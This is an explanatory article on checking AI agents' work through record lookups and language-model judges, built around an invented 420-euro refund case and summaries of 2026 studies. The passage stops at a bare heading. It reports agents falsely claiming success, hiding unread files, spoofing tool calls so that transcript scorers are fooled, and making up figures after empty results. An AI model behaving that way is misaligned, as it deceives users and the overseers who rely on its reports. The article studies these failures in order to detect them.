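# Verifying AI agents with record lookups and language-model judgement

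## What it means to check an agent's work

Verifying an AI agent means checking whether it has done its task correctly and whether its account of the task is true. An agent is a language model that works through several steps and uses tools to read or change data. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle bookings, often with nobody watching each step.

The two main ways to check an agent's work are lookups and reasoning checks. In a lookup, the checker queries a source outside the model, such as a booking database or a register of publications, and compares the answer with what the agent claimed or did. The source has to be authoritative, meaning that it settles this kind of fact and that the checked agent did not write it. In a reasoning check, the checker asks a language model, called the judge, whether the evidence meets a written criterion, such as one clause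 of a refund policy.

### Agents, tool calls and traces

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from an older textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors.

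Unlike a chatbot, an agent runs in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is finished or a person has to step in. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates this with receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the expense. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

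The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and supplies the inputs. Other software runs the operation and returns the result to the model, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The model therefore never accesses a booking database directly, and a developer can make the software refuse a request.

A trace is the full record of an agent's run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A booking agent's trace may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

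### Why the final message is weak evidence

A language model generates its closing message the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the message matches the tool results. An agent can write "Your refund has been processed" when it never called the refund tool, when the call returned an error, or when the refund was for the wrong amount. It can also write this after the customer received a refund that the company's rules forbade.

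Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim a success that the records contradict. The study used 9,876 runs of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service test with a simulated airline, shop and telephone company. The agent failed the task in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those, about 36 percent, its last message said the job was done. One airline agent, for example, reported a refund of 686 dollars that did not appear in the database. Agents made such claims in 45 to 48 percent of failed runs at the airline and the shop, but in only 3 percent at the telephone company, where the simulated customer also has tools and can see whether the repair worked. The lower rate may mean that a second observer reduces false claims, but the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 cases, and Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

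Newer models have the same problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review folders of documents or code, then checked the traces to see which files each agent had opened. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4 percent were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to make thoroughness difficult, so these rates do not carry over to easier work.

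The pattern extends to physical tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents that controlled a robot had to report at the end of each attempt whether they had succeeded, without seeing the verifier's verdict. They falsely claimed success in 15.0 to 34.2 percent of their failed attempts, depending on the agent.

A forbidden action is harder to spot than a false claim, because the agent's message about it is true. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a run in which an airline agent cancels a reservation at the customer's request, even though the policy forbids it, and the conversation ends politely. The run fails when its final database is compared with the correct one, but a judge that reads the conversation passes it.

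The trace is better evidence than the agent's message because the software around the model records the tool results. But agents can tamper with traces too. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. A database that the agent cannot alter unnoticed is more reliable evidence than a trace.

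### An invented example: the 420-euro refund

Suppose a travel company's AI agent proposes to refund 420 euros to a customer. The company refunds the price paid if the customer asks within 24 hours of booking, the airline cancels the flight, or a documented illness prevents travel. According to the booking record, the customer paid 390 euros for the flight 26 hours ago. The flight is still on the airline's schedule. The customer has sent a letter in which a doctor names an illness and advises rest but doesn't mention flying.

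The rules resemble those that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote for the simulated airline in *τ-bench*, the forerunner of τ²-bench. There, too, a customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking or when the airline has cancelled the flight, and travel insurance covers some other cases. The booking software does not check these conditions, so the agent has to check them before it cancels a booking. An agent that fails to do so can make the kind of forbidden cancellation that Im describes.

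"Is this refund right?" is too broad a question for a single check. It becomes manageable once the checker splits it into claims that each have their own evidence:

| Claim | How to settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer paid 420 euros | Lookup in the booking record | False: 390 euros |
| The customer booked less than 24 hours ago | Lookup in the booking record | False: 26 hours |
| The airline has cancelled the flight | Lookup in the flight schedule | False |
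| A documented illness prevents travel | Reasoning check on the doctor's letter | Open |

The claims do not all carry the same weight. The refund is right if

amount = price paid, **and** (within 24 hours **or** cancelled by the airline **or** illness prevents travel).

Three quick lookups showed that the amount is wrong and ruled out two of the three grounds. The proposal therefore fails, whatever the judge concludes about the letter. If the agent corrects the amount to 390 euros, the result will depend only on the letter, which the judge has to assess because no booking record can settle that question.

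A clerk could still check parts of that last question by lookup, such as whether the doctor who signed appears in a medical register, or whether the dates in the letter cover the day of the flight. But somebody has to read the letter to decide whether this illness, as the doctor describes it, keeps this person from travelling. In an automated system, the judge makes that decision. Either method can go wrong, since a record can be out of date and a judge can misread a letter.

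### False passes, false fails, base rates and abstentions

A check can make two kinds of error. In a false pass, the check accepts work that is wrong. For example, if the customer is well enough to fly but the judge accepts the letter, the company pays 390 euros it does not owe. In a false fail, the check rejects or flags work that is right, as when the customer cannot travel but the judge rejects the letter because the doctor did not mention flying.

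Besides pass and fail, a checker can abstain by returning "not established", as it should if the second page of the letter is missing. Abstaining is useful only if it leads to follow-up, such as sending the case to an employee or asking the customer for the missing page.

How much trust a verdict deserves also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are wrong before anyone checks them. Suppose the travel company runs its check on 1,000 refund proposals, all of them invented like the first, and later establishes the truth about each one:

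| | Check passes | Check fails | Check abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund is right | 810 | 63 | 27 | 900 |
| Refund is wrong | 15 | 80 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 825 | 143 | 32 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong refunds that get through, 15 in 100, or 15 percent. The detection rate is one minus the false-pass rate, or 85 percent, because the check rejects 80 of the wrong refunds and holds back another 5 by abstaining. The false-fail rate is 63 in 900, or 7 percent.

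These rates are easy to confuse with a different pair of numbers, which matter more to the person who acts on a verdict. Of the 825 refunds that passed, 15 are wrong, which is under 2 percent. Of the 143 that failed, 80 are wrong, or 56 percent, so nearly half of the rejections hit customers who were entitled to their money. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for the share of wrong work that the check rejects and *f* for the false-fail rate, the share of rejections that are justified is

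*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* = 0.10, *r* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.07, this gives the 56 percent. If the agent improves until only 1 percent of its proposals are wrong and the check stays the same, the result falls to about 10 percent, meaning that about nine in ten rejections are mistakes. The result falls because the check has fewer errors to find among about as many correct refunds.

Advani gives a real example of this arithmetic. There were 616 false successes and 8,146 true ones, so about 7 percent of the total were false. A small statistical classifier, trained on the text of the runs, ranked them by how suspicious they looked. Flagging the top 10 percent caught 72 percent of the false successes, but half of the flags were false alarms. Flagging 5 percent caught only 51 percent of the false successes, but 72 percent of the flags were correct. Flagging 20 percent caught 89 percent,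 but only 31 percent of the flags were correct. How many runs to flag depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a refund desk would have to weigh money lost against sick customers turned away.

### Before, during and after the run

A check serves a different purpose depending on when it takes place. It can happen after the agent has finished an answer but before anyone has relied on it. In the refund case, the sentence "you will receive 420 euros" would be checked before the customer reads it. Anthropic's developer documentation gives a more elaborate example. One agent writes a one-page brief with quotations, and a grader fetches every cited page and searches it for the quoted words, which is a lookup. The grader then decides whether each quotation supports the claim, which is a reasoning check. If it finds a fault, the first agent revises the brief.

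A gate is a check that an agent must pass before it may continue. It belongs before what Im calls the commit, the moment when the database changes, because a payment, unlike an answer, may be hard to reverse. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes automatic checks on the final output, automatic checks on tool behaviour, and human review, which pauses a run until a person or a policy approves a sensitive action. Checking only the final output would be too late for the refund, because the agent can pay before it writes its message. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

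What the gate tests matters as much as where it sits. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) uses a simulated service that has no operation for undoing a change. Before each tool call runs, a program checks whether the agent owns the tool and whether the inputs are admissible. Such a gate might well let the 420 euros through, since 420 is an admissible number. To stop the payment, the gate would have to compare the number with the booking record.

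Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found that 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, and that 80 percent of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Claude made these classifications, and the researchers could not see what happened further along in the systems of Anthropic's customers.

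Scoring happens after the run, too late to protect that customer, but the developer can learn from it how often the agent goes wrong and, when the scorer reads the trace, at which step. Yao and colleagues set the pattern for customer-service tests, in which someone writes down the correct final state of the database in advance and a program compares it with the state the agent left. The program also checks whether the agent told the customer the required facts. Barres and colleagues also allow other criteria, including plain-language statements about how the conversation went. A company with live customers usually has no such answer key, as Im points out, so it tends to have a judge read the trace.

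A matching database does not prove that the run was sound. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could return the right item without first getting the customer to confirm, which would break the policy but leave the same final state. For this reason, Anthropic combines several tests in its sample refund task. Record checks confirm that the refund went through and the ticket is closed, the trace must contain an identity check and a refund within the limit, and a judge decides whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had retrieved.

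The answer key can also be too narrow. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen. The scoring program, which compared records without using a judge, marked this as a failure. In Anthropic's view the agent had served the customer well, which makes the score a false fail.

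## What a lookup in an authoritative source can show

A lookup needs a claim precise enough to be true or false, an authoritative source for facts of that kind, a query that finds the relevant record, and a rule for comparing the record with the claim. In the refund example, the claim is that the customer paid 420 euros. The source is the booking database, the query retrieves the price paid under the customer's reservation number, and the rule is that the amount and currency must be the same in both.

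A lookup shows only whether a claim agreed with a source at the time of the query, not whether the source was right. Its value therefore depends on the choice of source and on each step between the claim and the verdict.

### The steps of a lookup and how each can fail

| Step | In the refund case | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the claim | Take "420 euros" from the agent's proposal | The agent wrote "four-twenty" and the program reads 4.20 |
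| Choose the source | Use the booking database | The checker uses the fare list, which holds today's price |
| Find the record | Search by reservation number | The customer has two bookings and the checker opens the other one |
| Query it | Ask for the price paid | The software ignores a misspelt field name and returns the total of both bookings |
| Compare | Set 420 against 390 | The program compares text and treats 390 and 390.00 as different |
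| Report | "False: 390 euros" | The report reads "booking found", which the agent takes as confirmation |

A program can easily compare two numbers, but it may have trouble finding the right number in a conversation. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, an agent might state a payment of 65.52 dollars as "sixty-five fifty-two". The researchers gave the same 744 checks to ordinary code and to a language model, then reviewed the cases where the two disagreed. The model was right in 7 of those cases and the code in 8, and all the code's errors came from parsing speech.

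A query can also return a valid record of the wrong thing. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. The archive numbered documents and page scans separately, and all but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent once cited a document number as a scan number, and the reference looked fine but led to the wrong item. A checker can guard against this by matching a second field, such as the passenger's name.

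Some sources return results for a different query from the one the checker intended, without any error message. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial directory for people with the rank "vp" at companies of a certain size and got 28,417 results. With "vice_president" they got none, because the directory did not use that term. When they wrote the company size in the wrong format, the directory dropped that condition and returned 160,884 people. Across services from 27 vendors, wrong inputs produced an error in all 111 cases where the machine-readable specification restricted the permitted values, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where only a written description restricted them. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose software they used to reach the vendors.

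Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found such failures in 11 of 15 public research services, with counts up to 691 times too large. A single response gives no sign of the fault, but extra queries can expose it. If *N* is the number of records that the service reports, then for any two conditions A and B

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A).

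Suppose a flight has 200 bookings. The counts of refunded and non-refunded bookings must add up to 200. A service that ignores the refund condition returns 200 for each count, and the total of 400 shows that something is wrong.

Even when a lookup works, the last step, reporting the result, can mislead. The archive's search tool fetched at most 20 documents and opened its output with "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Jeffries wrote false answers from output like this and asked three language models whether the output supported them. The models accepted the false answers all 90 times with the original wording, which left out search limits, totals or the fact that a page number was an estimate, and rejected them all 90 times when the wording disclosed those facts. Clearer wording helped much less with mixed-up document and scan numbers, where acceptance fell only from 18 to 14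 out of 30.

### What makes a source authoritative

No source is authoritative about everything. The booking database settles what the customer paid, but it cannot settle whether the customer is ill. Whether a source is authoritative for a given fact depends on four properties:

- **Responsibility.** The source belongs to whoever creates or officially records this kind of fact.
- **Independence.** The checked agent did not write the entry, and the entry does not derive from something the agent wrote.
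- **Currency.** The entry still holds at the time that matters for the decision.
- **Coverage.** The source includes the cases that the claim is about.

*StateWise* (2026) is a system that checks stored information against similar criteria before an agent acts on it. These are the record's scope, the authority and freshness of its source, and any newer or conflicting evidence. When observation cannot settle the question, as with a user's preference, the system asks the user.

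Some web pages qualify as authoritative sources: an airline's own status page can settle whether a flight is cancelled, while a travel blog cannot. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) argues that a page's wording cannot make it authoritative, because a malicious or outdated page could then gain authority by being labelled a correction. Whoever connects the source to the system has to establish where it comes from and what it covers. Large indexes can also contain errors. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a truncated title in Semantic Scholar and an entry in Google Scholar for a conference paper that does not exist. A conference's own proceedings are a better source for its papers.

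A log that the agent wrote is not independent of the agent. If it contains the line "price checked against booking", a lookup in the log only confirms that the agent wrote that line. The trace is a better source here because it can establish which tools the agent called.

A cached copy, meaning a stored duplicate of another source, has that source's authority only while it is fresh, and how long it stays fresh depends on the fact being checked. Yesterday's copy is usually recent enough to check the price of a completed booking, but not the status of today's flight. The system in *ChurnBench* (2026) keeps a registry of the source, last refresh and maximum age of each kind of data. Cached software licence assignments expire after one day, prices after seven and contract terms after thirty, and the system never stores consumption figures. A genuine document can also go out of date. *TRACE* (2026)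 gives the example of a booking confirmation, which remains authentic after the booking has been cancelled.

The hardest case is a database that the agent has just edited. A lookup can show whether the edit took effect, since the database software stores the change whatever the agent reports, but it can no longer show whether the content is correct. If the agent wrongly overwrites the price paid with 420 euros, a later lookup will return 420 and the error will pass the check. To catch it, the checker needs the value from before the edit or another record, such as the payment processor's.

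Even checking that an edit took effect requires care. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) note that the connection may time out after the server has acted, a new value may take time to become visible, only part of a change may go through, or another process may alter the record in the meantime. An agent that gets no reply and tries again could pay a refund twice. Their software therefore reads the record before retrying and reports whether the edit took effect as true, false or unknown. It repeats the action only if the result is false. It checks the values of all the expected fields, because an invoice can exist without its amount. In simulations with deliberate faults, this reduced duplicate actions, and about as many tasks succeeded as without the check.

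### Match, contradiction, no record, no answer

A checker should distinguish four possible results of a lookup. If the database holds the claimed 420 euros, the result is a match. If it holds 390, the result is a contradiction, and the claim fails. If it holds no booking under that reservation number, the result is "no record found". If the database is down, the result is "source unavailable", and the lookup provides no evidence about the claim.

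If a source is unavailable, the verifier should try the lookup again later. If the lookup finds no record, the verifier should check the query and what the source covers. Until then, both results should count as "not established".

Many systems don't distinguish between these results. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) notes that tools can return "Service under maintenance" or "No results found" as ordinary text, which agents often treat as the final answer. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that checks a model's reasoning against web sources. It flags a step as a factual error both when the sources conflict and when it finds no sources. The researchers chose this rule to miss as few errors as possible, and a person reviews the flags. An automatic gate using the same rule would reject correct work whenever a search found nothing.

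When a service returns an empty result because it did not understand the query, an agent can mislead the user. Li and colleagues studied 94 agent runs that ended this way. In 41 percent, the agent told the user that nothing existed, and in 12 percent it made up a figure. Only 11 agents tried another search term, and none found the data.

### When a missing record is evidence

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes two ways database researchers have traditionally interpreted a missing entry. Under the closed-world assumption, anything not in the database is false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown. Real sources often need some parts treated as complete and others not.

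*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) states that a missing record justifies the answer "no" only if the source is complete for its own scope and that scope contains everything the question asks about. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain title. A complete index of all the conference's papers can justify a "no", but the top 20 search results can't. Nor can a complete index of the main track, because the paper may have been in another track. Similarly, if the doctor in the refund case is missing from one country's medical register, they may still be licensed in another country.

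The formula for justified rejections from the first section shows how much completeness matters. Let *b* be the share of references that are invented and *c* the share of real publications that the index contains. If an invented reference never finds a match, the share of missing references that really are invented is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)).

If 5 percent of references are invented and the index holds 90 percent of real publications, only about 34 percent of the references missing from the index are invented. If the index holds 99.9 percent, the figure rises to 98 percent. Lookups will therefore produce many false alarms in fields with many unindexed publications.

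*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education, counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no such publication and the reference also contained demonstrably fabricated details. By contrast, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found that a language model with access to publication databases tends to flag a reference as soon as one lookup finds no match.

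Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models on 2,500 pairs of questions that differed only in whether the source was complete. When the right answer was "unknown" and the models had no instructions about completeness, they answered "no" in 37 percent (Qwen3.5-9B), 41 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 76 percent (Gemma-4-12B) of cases. Explaining the rule about completeness and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered these rates to 28, 12 and 25 percent. The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that it was incomplete.

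Telling a model which parts of a source are complete does not fully solve the problem. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) did so in every prompt, and several models then made the opposite mistake of answering "unknown" when the complete source justified a "no". In a version with one complete and one partial source, Mistral Medium 3.5 made this mistake in 29 percent of the relevant cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash rarely made it, but in 30 percent of the cases where the answer should have been "unknown", it treated absence from an incomplete source as proof of falsehood. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no errors of either kind, so a language model can do the task. Still, once someone has recorded what each source covers, ordinary code can apply the rule without these errors.

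### VERITYGATE: checking explanations against structured data

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, applied lookups to text that a language model writes about another program's results. The program chooses one to three credit cards for a person's spending pattern and outputs its evidence as structured records. The model explains the choice and lists, for each claim, the records, names and numbers it relies on. Ordinary code then puts every claim through four gates:

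1. The cited records must exist in the program's output.
2. The names must be on a list of allowed names from that output.
3. The numbers must match numbers in the output character for character, except that 0 to 3 are always allowed.
4. The claim must cite the right type of record. For example, a claim that a card's fee is worth paying must cite a break-even calculation.

Claims that fail go back to the model once for repair, with the error messages, and only claims that pass reach the user. Gupta tested three models, two of them from 2024, on 150 cases each in which the model had the full evidence. The table gives the number of errors before and after the repair, or the range across the three models where Gupta reports only that.

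| Gate | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record exists | 6 → 4 | 1–6 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 2. Name allowed | 47 → 43 | 0–47 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| 3. Number matches | 388 → 97 | 182 → 84 | 0 → 1 |
| 4. Right type of record | 885–985 → 652 | 885–985 → 753 | 985 → 841 |

The strongest model made almost no errors with records, names and numbers, but often cited the wrong type of record. The prompt did not list which type each claim needed, although the error messages did. In a smaller follow-up, 138 of the 139 claims that failed Gate 4 cited something, but not the required type of record. A claim rejected at Gate 4 is badly supported but may still be true.

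After the repair, the share of claims that passed all four gates rose from 19.7 to 28.0 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.1 to 54.3 percent for Sonnet. Llama's change, from 40.1 to 41.3 percent, was too small to distinguish from chance. Llama and Sonnet also gave users fewer passing claims per explanation than before.

Gupta's comparison with human raters showed that the program wrongly rejected some claims and missed an error in another. It rejected the figures in four claims that all three raters accepted, mainly because 2400.0 and 2400.00 are different strings. In another claim, the raters agreed that a phrase was unsupported, but the program found nothing to reject because the model had left its lists of names and numbers empty.

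Gate 3 is also weaker than a full lookup because it accepts any number that appears anywhere in the evidence. In the refund case, it would accept the claim that the customer paid 26 euros, since 26 appears in the record as the number of hours since booking. A lookup would compare the amount with the field for the price paid.

### Why a model with the right data can misreport it

The models in Gupta's test had the correct records in their prompts. But a language model generates its answer piece by piece, drawing on both the prompt and the patterns it learned in training, whereas a database program copies the field. A familiar name can therefore replace the one in the data. One model, for example, wrote "Amex Blue Cash" for a card recorded as "amex-bcp". Models also rounded numbers and reversed their signs.

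Other mistakes are not copying errors. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, includes arithmetic errors and omissions that change the meaning, such as leaving out a cancellation fee the tool had returned. *HINTBench* (2026) describes an agent that reported five uploaded files when the tool had returned three successes and two failures.

Telling the model that a result is unreliable may not help much. Dip and colleagues had seven models answer questions from a database with hidden faults, and 74.0 percent of the answers were wrong. Attaching a warning to results that failed a consistency check lowered the error rate only to 70.1 percent. The rate fell to 18.2 percent when the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined". It fell to 1.7 percent when the software withheld the suspect numbers, mostly because the models then gave no number. For a refund, it is safest to have the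 software insert the 390 euros from the booking record into the message.

### Where tool-based checking came from

Two influential projects from 2023 used outside sources to check a model's text. FActScore, by Sewon Min and colleagues, split a generated biography into short factual statements and measured what share of them Wikipedia supported. CRITIC, by Zhibin Gou and colleagues, had a model check its own draft with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and then revise it. In CRITIC and the automated version of FActScore, a language model had to interpret what the tool returned, so both combined a lookup with a reasoning check.

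Later systems extended this from finished text to the work of agents. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) extracts claims from a completed run, turns them into checks, runs them and reviews the evidence. Language models handle these tasks, while ordinary code controls the order and combines the results. On 445 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it was more accurate than the strongest competing system that relied on a language model's judgement. Its output includes the evidence for each decision and a list of what it could not resolve.

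## What a model's judgement against written criteria can show

The only question the lookups in the refund case left open was whether the customer's illness prevents travel. A judge can answer it, but a pass from a judge is weaker evidence than a match in a booking record, because it shows only that one model found the criterion met on the evidence it received.

The use of models as judges spread after 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare chatbot answers. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other.

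### The four inputs of a reasoning check

A reasoning check has four inputs: the criterion, the evidence shown to the judge, the model that acts as judge, and the form of verdict it may return. Changing any of them can change the verdict, so a record of the check should include all four.

Suppose the customer's flight leaves on 12 June, and the doctor's letter, dated 10 June, says "Ms Keller has acute sinusitis. I advise rest until 14 June." The criterion is the policy clause "a documented illness prevents travel", and the evidence is the letter and the flight date from the booking record. The judge may answer pass, fail or "not established".

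The judge can easily find the illness in the letter and check that the dates cover the flight. The words "prevents travel" are harder to judge. One judge might pass the letter because a person who needs rest should not spend a day in airports, while another might fail it because a passenger can rest in an aircraft seat. A judge might also take into account that changes in cabin pressure can make sinusitis painful, which is true but not in the letter. None of these judges has misread the letter, but the clause does not say how ill a customer has to be. The best verdict is therefore "not established", and the company should ask the doctor whether Ms Keller can fly on 12 June.

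### Writing criteria that a judge can apply

Anthropic advises developers to write tasks so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and warns that vague criteria lead to inconsistent judgements. "Prevents travel" fails that test. The company could replace it with five conditions:

| Condition | Words relied on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The patient is the customer | "Ms Keller" | Pass |
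| 2. The doctor names an illness or injury | "acute sinusitis" | Pass |
| 3. The period the doctor gives includes the day of the flight | "until 14 June" | Pass |
| 4. The doctor advises against travel | None | Fail |
| 5. The doctor prescribes bed rest, isolation or a hospital stay | "I advise rest" | Not established |

The customer qualifies if conditions 1 to 3 hold and at least one of conditions 4 and 5 holds. The overall verdict is still "not established", but the company now knows to ask whether the doctor meant bed rest. Under the rewritten conditions, a customer whose doctor only recommends a quiet week no longer qualifies, which is a policy decision for the company to make, not the judge.

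Each condition in the table covers one thing, so a failed check points to a specific problem. *Evaluating AI Agents*, the software company Hebbia's account of its own practice, recommends the same approach. It replaces questions such as "is this chart type appropriate?" with fixed rules, such as using a line chart for a continuous trend. But checking conditions separately makes omissions harder to notice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that judges given a complete, detailed list of criteria do better on tasks that demand completeness than judges given one condition at a time. A checker can add a criterion for the whole reply, such as whether it deals with everything the customer asked.

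The verdicts have no middle grade such as "partly met". In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of agents that write research reports, agreement between model judges and people rose by about 20 percentage points when the researchers reduced the number of grades from three to two. Some of that gain is expected because two grades leave fewer ways to disagree. When Hebbia needs finer distinctions, it adds criteria instead of grades.

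The quotation lets someone else review the verdict. A program can catch invented evidence by searching the letter for the quoted words, but finding them does not prove that they meet the condition. For longer documents, *VERDI* (2026) describes a criterion under which the judge checks each factual claim in a text against the source document and records a separate result for each one.

A judge that can answer "not established" doesn't have to guess. Anthropic also recommends letting a judge return "Unknown" when it is uncertain, according to besthub.dev's *Decoding Anthropic's Agent Evaluation Methodology*.

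Frequent disagreement among judges can reveal a vague criterion, and Hebbia uses disagreement to find such criteria. But a rewrite that gets the judges to agree may not be right. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model used the judges' own explanations to rewrite the clauses they had disagreed about. The judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people. Somebody who knows what the policy is for should therefore approve the new wording.

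### Questions that a lookup cannot settle

A lookup can confirm that a source exists and contains certain words, but not that it supports the claim. For example, an agent might write "the doctor has forbidden her to fly" and cite a real letter that doesn't support this. Detecting the error requires comparing the meaning of the claim with that of the letter.

Exceptions pose a similar problem, because they often depend on circumstances that no database field records. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation came with three written policies, which averaged about 20 rules, and the model had to list every rule that the conversation broke. At the easiest level, each rule applied independently. The next level added exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. At the hardest level, such rules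 used invented concepts, so models could not rely on familiar policies. GPT-5.5, the best model, produced exactly the right list in 54.0 percent of cases at the easiest level, 35.3 percent at the next and 12.9 percent at the hardest.

This scoring is harsh. If errors were independent, a judge that was right about each of 20 rules 97 percent of the time would get all 20 right only 54 percent of the time. The drop between levels is more informative and suggests that exceptions make judging harder, although the added rules also lengthen the policies.

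Records also cannot show whether the agent did what the user asked. Suppose a customer asks to move a flight to Friday, and the agent cancels it and refunds the correct amount. The refund and the cancellation both match the records, but the customer still wanted to fly. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on open-ended tasks that no scoring program can check, because developers have to rely on a judge for such tasks.

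### RuVerBench: how often judges are right

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how accurately language-model judges decide whether a finished piece of work meets a single criterion. Their test, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing one piece of work with one criterion. The work is a research report in 1,615 items and a coding agent's trace in the other 843. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the traces about 49,400.

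Two groups of people labelled every item independently. They accepted paraphrases, required evidence for every mandatory part of a criterion, and did not count an agent's stated plan as a completed action. The groups agreed on 90.4 percent of items, and the researchers resolved the rest by rechecking the evidence. The researchers had already removed about 6 percent of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as one that asked for the most up-to-date information without giving a date. The results therefore apply to well-written criteria, and a company's own criteria may be worse.

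The researchers scored judges by balanced accuracy, which gives satisfied and unsatisfied criteria equal weight:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (false-pass rate + false-fail rate) / 2.

The weighting matters because the coding agents met 698 of the 843 criteria. A judge that passed everything would be right 83 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as guessing. The table shows average balanced accuracy across four categories of criteria in each domain, in percent, for seven of the 18 models tested.

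| Judge | Research reports | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best model judges came close to the human annotators, although the comparison somewhat favours the humans because their own labels went into the answer key. Most models did clearly worse on the coding traces, where the evidence is spread over many tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. The models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

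When the researchers read through the leading models' mistakes, they found two main types. In "partial satisfaction", the judge accepts evidence that meets only part of a criterion as if it met the whole. For example, GPT-5.4 had to check whether an agent had combined similar software tests into one. It identified some combined tests, missed other repetitive ones and passed the work. In "requirement expansion", the judge adds a requirement that is not in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a suitable safeguard because the answer did not explicitly call the safeguard necessary.

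Judges can also answer a different question from the one asked. In one example, an agent had secret instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention this rule. It refused to reveal a key but told the user about the rule. The judge had to decide whether the agent had kept its instructions hidden, and it passed the agent because the agent hadn't revealed the key.

Accuracy also depended on how the researchers asked the question. They tested six models on a fifth of the items. When they asked about four or five criteria at once, every model did worse on the coding traces, often by more than 15 points. The effect on research reports was smaller and mixed. Telling the model to pass a criterion only if it was explicitly and completely met raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding traces by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A developer therefore has to test the wording on the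 model that will act as judge.

### How judges go wrong

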